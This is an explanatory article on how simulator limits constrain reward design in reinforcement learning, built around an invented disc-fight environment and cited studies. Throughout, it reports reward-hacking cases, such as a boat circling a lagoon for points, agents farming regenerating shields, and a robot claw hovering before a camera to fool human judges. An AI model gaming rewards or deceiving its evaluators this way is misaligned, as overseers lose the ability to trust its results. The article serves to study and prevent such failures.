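# Simulator limits on reward design: rewarding only what the training environment can represent

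## What a simulator must contain before a behaviour can be rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn as high a numerical score as it can. The agent usually does most of its practising in a simulator, or training environment. This program stores the state of a made-up world, updates it in response to the agent's actions and returns what the agent observes.

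A reward function is the code or model that turns what happened in the simulator into the score that training maximises. A designer who wants agents to heal their allies can add a bonus for healing in one line. But the bonus can respond only to events that the simulator computes, so it can't teach healing if the simulator doesn't model it.

### A combat simulator with very little in it

In an invented example, two teams of five discs fight on a square. Each disc starts with 100 health and can see and fire up to 10 units away. The winning team gets a bonus of 1. Each fight is one episode, which ends when one team eliminates the other or after 200 steps. Discs cannot heal, the square has no walls and nothing blocks sight. The designer wants the discs to heal wounded allies, take cover and break line of sight by getting something opaque between themselves and an enemy.

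Research simulators can be nearly this bare. SMAX, the StarCraft-like combat environment in *JaxMARL* (2023), has no health regeneration, shields or healer units. Its developers designed it to run many copies in parallel. On one scenario, 10,000 copies together ran 2.7 million steps per second, compared with 83 for a single copy of the original StarCraft version.

At each step, the disc simulator's state consists of the position and health of all ten discs. Each disc takes an action, such as moving or firing at an enemy in range. A transition function computes the next state from the current state and the actions, so a disc loses health when a shot hits it. Each disc then receives a reward and an observation of only what lies within 10 units. A disc picks its actions using a policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy so that it earns more reward.

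*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes an open-source library that gives simulators a standard interface. The paper writes this loop as a few functions. Given the current state s and an action a, the simulator draws the next state s′ from a transition function T(s, a), draws the observation from O(s′) and computes the reward as R(s, a, s′).

Training maximises the sum of rewards over time, usually giving later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a team choosing its first move values the win bonus at about 0.61 if the win will come on step 50, and at about 0.14 if it will come on step 200. The bonus therefore favours quick wins, even though the designer never wrote a reward for speed.

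The two ways a fight can end also affect the learning algorithm differently. Towers and colleagues call it termination when the state ends the episode, as elimination does, and truncation when the clock does. After termination no further reward can follow, so the algorithm values the future at zero. After truncation the fight could have continued, so the algorithm uses an estimate of the final state's value. They give the example of a racing car, which has no reason to avoid crossing the finish line on course for a crash if the line terminates the episode. In the disc fight, a designer who codes the 200-step limit as a termination trains the discs to treat everything after step 200 as worthless, so the algorithm values a team at full health at the cut-off no more than one that is nearly dead.

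### What a reward function can read

The reward function R(s, a, s′) depends only on the simulator's states and actions, so it gives the same reward to any two courses of events that produce the same states and actions, even if the designer thinks of them as different. For example, the designer may picture a disc crouching behind a crate, but the simulator stores only the disc's position and health, which are the same with or without the crate.

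The reward function R can depend on the whole state, including enemies far beyond a disc's sight, while the disc's policy receives only the disc's observation. A designer could reward a disc for keeping clear of an enemy it cannot see, but the disc could not tell when it was earning the reward.

Newer environments work similarly. In *VisGym* (2026), a suite of environments for agents that handle images as well as text, the step function returns zero reward until the episode ends. If the agent's own action ended the episode, the function computes a final score from the environment state. If the agent attempts an unsupported action, it receives only the feedback "invalid action".

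Human judges can help reward behaviours that are hard to put into code, but they see only what the simulator shows. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine learning systems that surprised their makers, recounts an experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot claw and judged whether it was grasping an object. They saw the scene from a single camera, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues for depth. Adding visual cues would not help someone judge whether a disc had taken cover, because the square contains nothing to take cover behind.

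People bring common sense and physical intuition to games, so they follow rules that nobody programmed. Designers who expect the same of an agent tend to leave those rules out of the code, but Dharna and colleagues write that an agent is "bound only by what is actually implemented". If a rock is painted on a square but doesn't block shots, a human player may still duck behind it, while a trained policy has nothing to gain from doing so.

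Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) make a related point about systems outside games in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley. An agent can learn a policy that is optimal for the environment its designer specified and still miss the purpose of the real activity. In one of their examples, the designer of a self-driving car can have it monitor the eye movements of pedestrians at the kerb to predict who is about to cross, or simply have it keep a standard distance behind other road users. The second is far easier to train. But once the designer has left pedestrians' eyes out of the state, they cannot reward the car for reading a pedestrian's glance, because the state contains no record of it.

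The environment must therefore support any behaviour that the designer rewards. A simulator supports a behaviour if it has the state that the behaviour changes, the actions that make it up, the consequences and drawbacks that give it a purpose, and observations from which a policy can tell when to use it. It needs these only for the rewarded behaviour, so it doesn't have to model a complete world. The disc simulator is good enough to teach five discs to concentrate their fire on one enemy. It can also teach retreat, because a disc that moves more than 10 units away from an enemy is out of both sight and range. However, a designer who looks only at how often the enemy sees a disc could easily mistake retreat for hiding.

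When the simulator lacks a mechanic (a rule of the simulated world, such as healing or collision with walls), or has it only in part or in a faulty form, a reward can fail in four ways:

- The reward never varies: health in the disc simulator only ever falls, so a bonus for health restored to an ally pays zero in every fight, whatever the discs do.
- The reward pays for a stand-in, something measurable that takes the place of the behaviour, such as standing close to a wounded ally, which a disc can do without healing anyone.
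- The agent farms a half-built mechanic, as StarCraft agents did, in a case that Dharna and colleagues recount, when they let enemy shields regenerate so as to shoot them down again for more reward.
- The agent earns its reward through a simulator error, as the seekers did in a hide-and-seek experiment from the same collection when they surfed on top of boxes to reach the hiders.

### A wrong reward or a deficient simulator

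Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Dharna and colleagues sort such cases into two broad, overlapping categories. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, and the agent scores well within the rules while missing the underlying goal. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but a glitch, omission or unplanned interaction in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. Designers usually repair a flawed reward by changing which behaviours earn reward, and a flawed environment by fixing bugs or adding code to enforce constraints they had left implicit.

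*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) treats the choice of training environment, along with reward design, as part of specifying a task. It describes the underlying problem with a simulator bug as a "failure of abstraction", in which the designer made an assumption, often without noticing, that does not hold in the simulated world.

The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a famous example of a flawed reward, and it shows how little one can tell from the reward alone. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing, and included the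 game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Clark and Amodei treat this as a misspecified reward. Krakovna and colleagues more specifically describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward on the way to a goal that makes the task easier to learn. They warn that shaping can change the best policy unless it is potential-based, meaning that the extra reward equals the discounted change in some score of the state. Potential-based shaping would have removed the incentive to circle in the lagoon. Suppose the score is the boat's progress along the course. A boat that completes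 a circle is back where it began, so, ignoring the discount, it loses on one half of the circle whatever it gains on the other, and its total shaping reward for the lap is zero.

Dharna and colleagues also classify CoastRunners as a case of flawed reward, but they argue that one has to consider the whole environment along with the reward. In their judgement, the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the game's designers had laid out the targets slightly differently or left out the lagoon, though this judgement does not come from a run on an altered track.

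Simple algebra still supports it. Suppose that each target is worth p points, that the course has N targets which a racing boat hits once each, and that a lap of the lagoon, with its three targets, takes L steps. In an episode of H steps, circling scores about 3pH/L and racing scores Np, so circling scores more whenever 3H/L is larger than N. If the targets do not repopulate, the lagoon yields 3p only once, and racing scores more on any course with more than three targets. The code that awards p points for a target is identical in both versions, so the change in the best policy comes from the game's repopulation rule.

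Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between their categories "necessarily fuzzy", and one of their StarCraft cases illustrates this. Agents learned to leave the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought well enough to raise the reward. The researchers changed the boundary logic and classified the case as a fault of the environment. They write that it would have counted as a hack of the reward if they had instead penalised the agents for the handover. Because the label depends on the repair, it is little help to a designer who has not yet chosen one.

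A more practical test is whether any function of the simulator's states and actions could reward the behaviour. CoastRunners passes this test for finishing the race, because the game has a course, boats that move along it and a finish, but OpenAI's reward still failed. The simulator must support a behaviour before it can be rewarded, but that support does not make a reward correct. A better reward, for progress or for finishing place, can fix such a case.

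Healing cannot be rewarded among the discs on the open square, because no disc's health ever goes up. The disc simulator allows too little, whereas most of the deficient environments that Dharna and colleagues describe let agents do things the designers never meant to allow. A bonus for restored health would be sensible in a game with medics, and the designer wrote it correctly, but raising or rewording it makes no difference here.

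## Listing what each behaviour needs and checking the simulator for it

The designer of the disc fight could have known that a healing bonus was useless before running any training. They only had to write down what healing consists of and look for each part in the simulator's code. For this check, the designer turns the conditions for supporting a behaviour into five questions and answers them for one behaviour at a time:

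1. State: does the simulator store anything that differs between a fight with the behaviour and a fight without it?
2. Actions: can the agent bring that difference about?
3. Consequences: does the difference change what happens later, such as who survives?
4. Costs: does the agent give something up for it, so that at some moments it would do better to do something else?
5. Observations: does the agent receive the information that tells it when to act?

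No reward can produce a behaviour if the simulator lacks the state or actions it needs. If the simulator lacks something else the behaviour needs, a reward can still make the agent perform the actions. However, if the behaviour has no consequences in the simulator, the agent performs it only for the bonus, and if it has no drawback, the agent has no reason to stop. An agent whose observations leave out the cue for the behaviour cannot tell when to perform it.

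### Four behaviours on the open square

The table applies the questions to four behaviours that the designer might want from the discs.

| Behaviour | State | Actions | Consequences | Costs | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healing an ally | Health exists but only falls | None | Would matter, since healthier discs survive longer | None, as there is no action to pay for | Health of allies within 10 units |
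| Taking cover | No solid objects | Moving, but with nowhere to go | None: nothing stops a shot | None | Nothing to observe |
| Breaking line of sight | Distance only | Moving out of range | The enemy can neither see nor hit the disc | The disc cannot fire back | Enemies within 10 units |
| Flanking an enemy | Positions, but no facing | Moving round the enemy | Blocks some escape routes; shots do the same damage from every side | The team has to split up | Allies and enemies within 10 units |

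Healing and cover immediately fail the check, but flanking is less clear-cut. The simulator stores positions, so the designer can detect two discs attacking one enemy from opposite sides, and a bonus would teach the discs to take those positions. In most combat games, though, players flank because an enemy has a blind or weakly armoured side, and a disc has neither. In the simulator, flanking only makes it harder for the enemy to run away. The row for breaking line of sight has no gaps, but this is misleading because every entry in it describes retreat.

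When adding a mechanic, it is easy to forget to specify what a disc gives up by using it. Suppose the designer adds an action that restores 10 health to an ally. If a disc can heal and fire in the same step, it can heal whenever a nearby ally is wounded without having to choose between the two. If healing uses up the step, the disc gives up a shot each time and has to learn when 10 health for an ally is worth more than the damage the shot would have done.

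The question about actions also covers how a command takes effect. Antonova and Cruciani (2017) point out in *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* that a patient given a medicine may not take it. They trained a policy for a Baxter robot, which had to swing a tool in its gripper to a target angle by moving its arm and loosening or tightening its grip. Their simulator was simple, but it added random delays of up to 10 percent to the arm and finger movements, and 10 percent noise to the friction. On the real robot, the policy succeeded in about 93 percent of trials with the tool they had modelled and about 83 percent with a tool they had not. Policies trained in V-REP, a general-purpose simulator that matched the real robot's physics more closely, failed completely and swung the tool in random directions or dropped it.

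Antonova and Cruciani blame V-REP's oversimplified model of control. The two simulators also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. It still shows that a detailed simulator can lack something a task needs and that a crude one can be good enough.

The state a behaviour needs is harder to identify when people recognise the behaviour by eye. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot dog that should trot, moving diagonal pairs of legs in alternation. If the reward is only for forward motion, the robot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag the hind ones. The simulator can represent trotting because it models the joints and the feet's contact with the ground, but "trot forward" does not specify which of these quantities the reward should use. The paper's method, which uses language models to write and revise rewards,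 therefore begins by expanding the request into a specification that lists the relevant physical signals and the likely failures.

### When no reward can teach a behaviour

A trajectory τ is the full record of states and actions in one episode. We can write a behaviour as a predicate B, where B(τ) = 1 if the behaviour occurs in τ and B(τ) = 0 otherwise. For healing, B(τ) = 1 if any disc's health rises from one step to the next. A trajectory is reachable if some policy could produce it in the simulator.

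Suppose B has the same value on every reachable trajectory. If the value is 0, no policy performs the behaviour, so no reward can teach it. If the value is 1, every policy already performs it, so there is nothing to teach. In both cases, a bonus that depends only on B adds the same amount k to every episode. The expected score of each policy π changes from J(π) to J(π) + k, so the ranking of the policies does not change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call a reward function trivial if every policy has the same expected score under it. A healing bonus on the open square is trivial in this sense.

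Designers may overlook a predicate that always equals 1, such as "never shoot through a wall" in the open square, which has no walls. A designer who logged this rule would see perfect compliance from the first episode and might attribute it to training.

The transition function only ever subtracts from health, so reading it is enough to prove that healing never occurs. Running the simulator can't prove this, because a predicate that stayed at 0 through a thousand fights might equal 1 in a fight that none of the tested policies reached.

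For the same reason, a reward cannot favour one behaviour over another in a situation that never arises. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment with two states, one of which the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state earn the same reward, so no reward function can favour one of them. Similarly, if the discs train only on the open square, no reward can favour policies that would make them duck behind a wall.

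A predicate that varies may still describe the wrong thing. On the open square, for example, the definition of line of sight ends up describing something else.

### How line of sight becomes distance

In a simulator with obstacles, disc j can see disc i when two conditions hold:

visible(i, j) = [distance(i, j) ≤ 10] and [nothing opaque lies on the straight line from i to j]

On the open square nothing is opaque, so the condition about the straight line always holds and drops out:

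visible(i, j) = [distance(i, j) ≤ 10]

A disc breaks line of sight at step t if an enemy can see it at t but not at t + 1. In this simulator, an enemy sees a disc whenever the distance between them is at most 10, so the bonus for breaking line of sight just rewards a disc for moving out of the circle of radius 10 around the enemy. Rewording the bonus does not help, because visibility here depends only on distance.

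The discs can also exploit this. Suppose the designer rewards a disc with 0.02 each time it breaks line of sight, and an enemy stands still. A disc at the edge of the circle can step out and back in repeatedly, leaving up to about 100 times in a 200-step fight. Ignoring the discount, its rewards total about 2, twice the bonus for winning. If the designer instead rewards every step spent out of sight, a disc gets the most reward by staying far away for the whole fight.

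An ambush, in which a disc sees an enemy that cannot see it, fails for a different reason. Both discs see 10 units in every direction, so if one can see the other, the other can see it too. The ambush predicate is therefore 0 on every trajectory, and a bonus for it would always be 0.

Retreating and hiding also work differently against an enemy that moves. A disc behind a wall can stay where it is while the enemy comes closer, but a disc on the open square has to keep backing away to stay out of sight, until it reaches the edge.

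### Behaviours that depend on what came before

Suppose the designer also wants each disc to move at least once between shots. Some fights satisfy this predicate and others don't, but the simulator stores only positions and health. A disc that has just arrived at a spot and a disc that has just fired from the same spot can therefore be in identical states. If both now fire, the reward R(s, a, s′) must be the same, although only the disc that just moved is following the rule.

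Abel and colleagues study this limit for all Markov rewards, which, like R(s, a, s′), cannot depend on anything earlier than the current state. They prove that whether a designer specifies a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state is the agent's position. Suppose that the agent can start on any square and that some reward makes "always left" and "always up" both optimal. Then left and up are both optimal moves on every square. An agent that zigzags between them scores as well as one that keeps to a single direction, so the reward fails to express the task.

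Such tasks are not rare, at least in very small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. For each set, they checked whether any Markov reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though the researchers warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

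The result is weaker than it may sound, because it depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal by rewarding the agent for the action that policy takes, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same state. A Markov reward can therefore express "always retreat to the left" but not "pick a direction and keep to it". They still prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. That seems the right standard for the discs, whose training will almost certainly stop short of the best policy.

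Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a suitable Markov reward exists and, if so, constructs it. The algorithm needs a finite environment and an explicit specification of the task, such as a list of acceptable policies, but even a coarse version of the disc fight has far too many policies to list. Their result about changes of environment is more useful in practice. A task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward expressing it in all of them, so a designer who adds a new map should check the reward again.

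### What adding memory repairs

The usual fix is to add the relevant history to the state. For the rule about moving between shots, one bit per disc is enough. The simulator sets the bit to 1 when the disc moves, rewards a shot only if the bit is 1, and resets the bit to 0 after each shot. On the grid, the simulator can store the agent's last direction and reward the agent for repeating it.

*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for goals that depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. It adds a running total z to the state, updated at each step by z′ = z + r(s, a). For any policy that depends on the whole history, there is then a policy that depends only on the current state and total and produces the same distribution over states and totals.

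A reward machine is a more general form of memory. It has a few nodes, moves between them when certain events occur, and gives a reward that depends on the node it is in. The rule for the discs needs two nodes, "has moved" and "has just fired". *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) tries to recover such a machine from an agent's behaviour, and notes that several machines can make the same policy optimal. A designer who has seen only the behaviour therefore can't be sure which events the reward depended on.

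With unlimited memory, a reward can express a very wide range of goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a utility u that scores whole histories. They define the reward for a new step t after a history h as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history with the step added. When the rewards are summed over an episode without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history. But computing this reward can require a record of everything that has happened.

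Bowling and colleagues also work out when a reward doesn't need that record. The main extra condition is that adding the same first step to two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them but must not reverse it. The rule for the discs violates this condition. After a shot, the designer prefers "move, then fire" to "fire, then move", but after a move, the designer may prefer "fire, then move" because the damage comes sooner.

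The policy and the reward function both need access to the memory. Without it, the policy can't distinguish the disc's shots that will be rewarded from those that won't. A network that carries information from step to step can track its own moves, but one that responds only to the current observation needs the extra bit included in that observation.

Memory does nothing for healing. A memory is computed from the trajectory, and no reachable trajectory contains a heal to remember.

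Some requirements concern what an agent could have done. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". They prove that an ordinary Markov reward typically cannot express such a task, and they sketch specialised algorithms for these tasks instead. The discs always meet this example requirement, because nothing on the open square can block their way back.

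### A reward model that received one frame at a time

The same problem can arise when the simulator supports the behaviour but the reward receives too little information about it. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to eat apples in a three-dimensional arena. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it, and the apple then vanishes. Two apples lay in the open and one was behind a gate.

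The rewards came from contractors, who watched short video clips and drew a curve for each. The curve rose as the agent approached the nearest visible apple and fell as it moved away. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the curve's height from a single frame. It could therefore estimate how close an apple was, but it could not recognise eating, because a frame without an apple looks much the same whether the agent has just eaten one or never came near one.

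Rahtz and colleagues reasoned that the best policy under this reward would be to walk up to an apple and stay there. So they added a hand-written rule that gives a bonus of 100 if the predicted reward reaches at least 0.7 and then drops to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The drop is meant to show that the agent was next to an apple that has now disappeared. The reward model had no memory, so the rule supplies a small one. In principle, the rule might also reward an agent that walks up to an apple and quickly turns away, since the contractors drew their curves for visible apples only.

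With the bonus, the agent ate an average of two of the three apples in the version of the arena with open edges, while an agent moving at random ate one. Rahtz and colleagues also trained a version in which contractors labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral, and eating an apple counted as good. They gave this reward model five frames at a time, because recognising that an apple has gone requires comparing frames.

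It still did worse and barely managed one apple. Rahtz and colleagues put this down to scarce examples, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating anything. So we can't tell from the comparison how much the extra frames helped. But the result shows that a reward can be hard to learn when the behaviour rarely appears in the data, even if the predicate varies and the reward model has enough memory.

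### Writing the state before the reward

Designers often begin with the reward because it describes what they want. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, tested the opposite order with language models that write whole training environments. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a set of states and actions with their transitions and rewards.) Their system, ARPG, turns a request such as "make the humanoid walk forward without falling" into a trained policy, whereas earlier tools such as Eureka write only the reward.

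In ARPG, a series of language-model agents each write one part of the design and pass it on:

task description → parameters → objective → variables → constraints → equations → state, actions and reward

The parameters include the length of an episode and the height below which the robot counts as fallen. A separate agent reads the robot's file and summarises what the joints can do. The variables are the quantities needed to describe the objective, such as the robot's height and forward speed, so the agent that writes the reward already has a list of quantities it can use. If an agent reports low confidence in its part, an error-correction agent goes through a checklist and reports any faults, while the earlier parts stay unchanged.

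Je-Gal and colleagues compared ARPG with other systems on five tasks in Isaac Lab, a robot simulator, running each system ten times per task. Each cell in the table gives the number of runs in which the problem was well formulated, the number in which the code ran, and the number in which the trained policy did the task, which meant succeeding in at least 16 of 20 test episodes.

| Task | ARPG | Codex (GPT-5.2) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | GPT-5.2 with error logs |
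|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 10 / 10 / 10 | 10 / 6 / 6 | 10 / 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 / 10 |
| Ant (walk on four legs) | 10 / 9 / 9 | 4 / 8 / 4 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2 / 3 / 1 |
| Humanoid (walk on two legs) | 9 / 7 / 4 | 1 / 5 / 1 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 1 / 3 / 0 |
| Reach (move a hand to a target) | 9 / 9 / 9 | 4 / 3 / 2 | 5 / 10 / 3 | 0 / 6 / 0 |
| Lift (pick up an object) | 10 / 9 / 4 | 0 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

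GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 also had to write everything in a single attempt, and neither produced an environment that ran. Even code that ran often failed to teach the task. Claude Code's environments for Lift ran nine times out of ten, but none produced a working policy.

With only ten runs, four successes are compatible with a true rate of 17 to 69 percent, and no successes with a rate of up to 28 percent, so ARPG's lead on Lift is uncertain. A single researcher judged whether the problems were well formulated, without knowing which system had written them. Runs with a working policy automatically counted as well formulated.

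A version of ARPG whose agents wrote their parts in parallel, with error correction still on, provides better evidence for the order itself. On Reach and Lift, its code executed in at least nine of ten runs, but it never produced a well-formulated problem or a working policy. Je-Gal and colleagues expect better models to need fewer separate agents because they will track more of these dependencies themselves.

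Their failure cases include rewards that depend on unavailable or inconsistent state variables. In some of Codex's designs for Ant, the observation gave the robot's velocity relative to its own body, while the reward was for speed along a fixed axis of the world. The designs didn't specify how to convert between them. The two velocities match as long as the robot faces along the axis. If it turns by 90 degrees and walks straight ahead at 1 metre per second, its speed along the axis is zero, but code that uses the body-relative velocity still rewards it for the full 1 metre per second.

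Some designs for Lift had a similar mismatch. They computed the reward from the object's height relative to its starting height, but ended the episode at an absolute height, without specifying how the two were related. The thresholds in different designs were −0.05, 0.25 and 0.32. A reader of such a design can't tell whether an object resting on the table already counts as dropped. Other designs for Lift rewarded height only after the robot had grasped the object firmly, so the main reward stayed constant until the robot had solved the hardest part of the task without help from that reward.

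Je-Gal and colleagues judged designs by criteria that include specific versions of several of the audit's checks. A design for Lift fails if the object's position exists in the simulator but the policy cannot observe it. If the reward in Reach penalises abrupt changes of action, the design must specify whether the previous action comes from an observation or a declared memory.

Je-Gal and colleagues also gave ARPG a vaguer description of the Humanoid task. Most of the corrections then concerned the objective (what counts as success) and the variables (which quantities measure it). In a separate review of 50 Humanoid runs, correction raised the share of satisfied checklist items from 51 to 75 percent in the parts it revised. But in 30 of 420 cases it broke an item that had been fine before, so a designer who repairs one entry in the audit should recheck the others.

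## Rewards with no mechanic behind them: constant terms and stand-ins

A designer who skips the audit will probably leave the healing bonus in the disc fight's reward function. The bonus does no harm there, because it is always zero. It becomes harmful when the designer notices that no disc has learned to heal and rewrites the bonus until its value varies, perhaps by rewarding discs for surviving or for standing near wounded ones.

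### Why a constant term gives no learning signal

Many algorithms make the moves of a fight more likely if the fight earned more than expected, and less likely if it earned less. In the simplest version, one fight changes the network's weights in proportion to

(G − b) ∇ log π(τ)

Here G is the fight's total reward and b is a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually earns. The last factor is the change in weights that makes the fight τ more likely. If the designer adds a constant k to every fight's reward, G rises by k and b soon does too, so G − b ends up unchanged. Without a baseline, k still cancels on average, because the probabilities of all possible fights add up to 1, so the policy cannot make every fight more likely. The constant then only makes individual updates noisier.

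Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the score of attempt i, called its advantage, as

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If four attempts earn 0, 0, 1 and 1, their advantages are about −1, −1, 1 and 1. Adding 5 to each reward also adds 5 to the mean, so the advantages don't change. If all four attempts earn the same, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. Only a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, if the designer uses one, can still change the weights.

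This happens often in practice. He and colleagues trained language models on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In 28 to 45 percent of training batches, the advantages collapsed completely, while the loss and accuracy curves looked stable. Across 245 training runs, the rate of collapse early in training explained 62 percent of the variance in final accuracy. The runs also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, so we can't tell from the correlation how much of the lost accuracy the collapse caused.

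When every attempt at a maths problem earns 0, the model has usually missed an answer that exists, but on the open square there is no heal to find. When all the real rewards in a group are equal, the remedy that He and colleagues propose includes invented rewards in the calculation of the group's mean and standard deviation. If every real attempt earned 0, the invented rewards are positive, so the mean rises above zero and each real attempt gets the same negative advantage. For maths, this shifts probability away from wrong answers, and the method raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. For healing, it would make the discs less likely to repeat what they had just done, but nobody would heal in the fights they tried instead.

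Unlike a constant reward, a reward that varies only slightly can still give a strong signal, because the formula above divides by σ. This scales small differences up to the size of large ones unless σ is about as small as ε. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses advantages whose variance grows with that of the reward, and so derives that the size of the update scales with the reward's standard deviation. Under that assumption, a nearly constant reward would give almost no signal.

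This causes a problem for rewards with several terms. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) works out the case in which a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, so an added reward for diversity supplies all of the group's reward variance. If we apply this to the discs, a group of fights that all end in victory has a constant win bonus. Any other term that varies then determines the whole update, and its weight cancels when the formula divides by σ, so giving a doubtful bonus a small weight doesn't make it safe here.

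### A constant per step pays for stalling

Suppose the designer now gives a team a reward of 0.01 for every step on which it "stays healed", and the code checks only that the team still has a disc alive. The term is the same at every step, so its total depends only on how long the fight lasts. Ignoring the discount, a team that wins at step 60 earns 1 for the win and 0.6 for the steps, or 1.6 in total. If it delays the win until step 200, it earns 3. The delay adds 1.4, which is more than the reward for winning. Even a team that never wins earns 2 by step 200, which is more than a team earns by winning before step 100.

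Discounting weakens this effect. With a win bonus W and a payment c per step, delaying a certain win by one step pays if

c γ > W (1 − γ)

With W = 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold for c is about 0.0101. A value of 0.01 is just below that, so the team becomes almost indifferent to when it wins, whereas the original reward strongly favoured quick wins. With γ = 0.999, the threshold drops to about 0.001, and the same value clearly rewards stalling.

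A constant penalty has the opposite effect. If the designer subtracts 0.01 for every step "out of cover" on a square that has no cover, a team that expects to lose scores higher by losing quickly, because its total penalty is 0.2 if it loses at step 20 and 2 if it loses at step 200.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. They rewarded the agents for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, so they earned a high reward for survival without flying through the level.

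Theory papers often assume that episodes never end. A reward of c at every step is then worth c/(1 − γ) under every policy. This result does not carry over to the disc fight, because a team can influence when the fight ends and so how many times it collects the reward.

### Finding the constant terms

Designers can find constant terms by logging each part of the reward separately. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) builds this into a system in which the language model GPT-4 writes rewards for simulated robots. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the state and actions. It writes 16 candidate rewards, and the system trains a policy with each. The best candidate goes back to GPT-4 with a record of how each part changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new ones. After five such rounds, repeated from several starts, Eureka's rewards beat those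 of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks.

Under its instructions, GPT-4 should consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding any reward component whose values are "near identical throughout". If the success rate stays near zero, it must rewrite the whole reward.

This advice is sound for a component the agent has not yet learned to influence, but it doesn't distinguish such a component from one the simulator cannot change. Rescaling the healing bonus does nothing because the bonus is always zero. Eureka also uses a hand-written measure of success to pick the best candidate. If that measure were health restored, every candidate would score zero and GPT-4 would have to keep rewriting.

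Another instruction forbids GPT-4 from using any variable that the simulator doesn't already have. This stops it from inventing a record of heals to reward, but it could still write a bonus that uses existing positions and health as a stand-in for healing.

A designer reading such a log could miss the flaw in the reward for "staying healed". If the log adds up the reward over each fight, the total climbs from 0.6 to 2 as the discs learn to stall, which looks like progress. Eureka also records episode length, and a designer who looks at both curves will see that the total is rising because the fights last longer.

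Newer reward-writing systems do part of the check before training. ROOT and ARPG list the relevant quantities before they write the reward, which can reveal a missing one earlier. For GRPO, He and colleagues measure the share of groups in which the rewards are nearly identical. They use the total reward, so their measure misses a constant component whenever another component varies.

A constant term can also start to matter when the environment changes. If another developer later adds medics to the disc fight, the forgotten healing bonus starts to affect training at a weight that nobody has tested. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies the same problem with a robot whose reward is designed for grass and dirt but which later meets lava. In a training world without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour,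 so the designer's choice between them is not evidence of what the designer thinks of lava.

The method treats the written reward as a clue to the intended one. It considers all the rewards that would have made the written one a good choice in the training world, and the robot plans cautiously where those rewards differ. In a small grid world, this robot went round the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally drove through it. The method is for agents that still use a reward to plan after deployment, so it would not help a disc whose trained network maps observations to actions.

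### Paying a disc to stand near the wounded

The designer next rewards proximity, which the simulator can represent. A medic must be close to a patient, so each disc now earns 0.02 for every step it spends near a wounded ally. A disc that stays there for 100 steps earns 2, twice the win bonus, without restoring any health. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is about 1.27.

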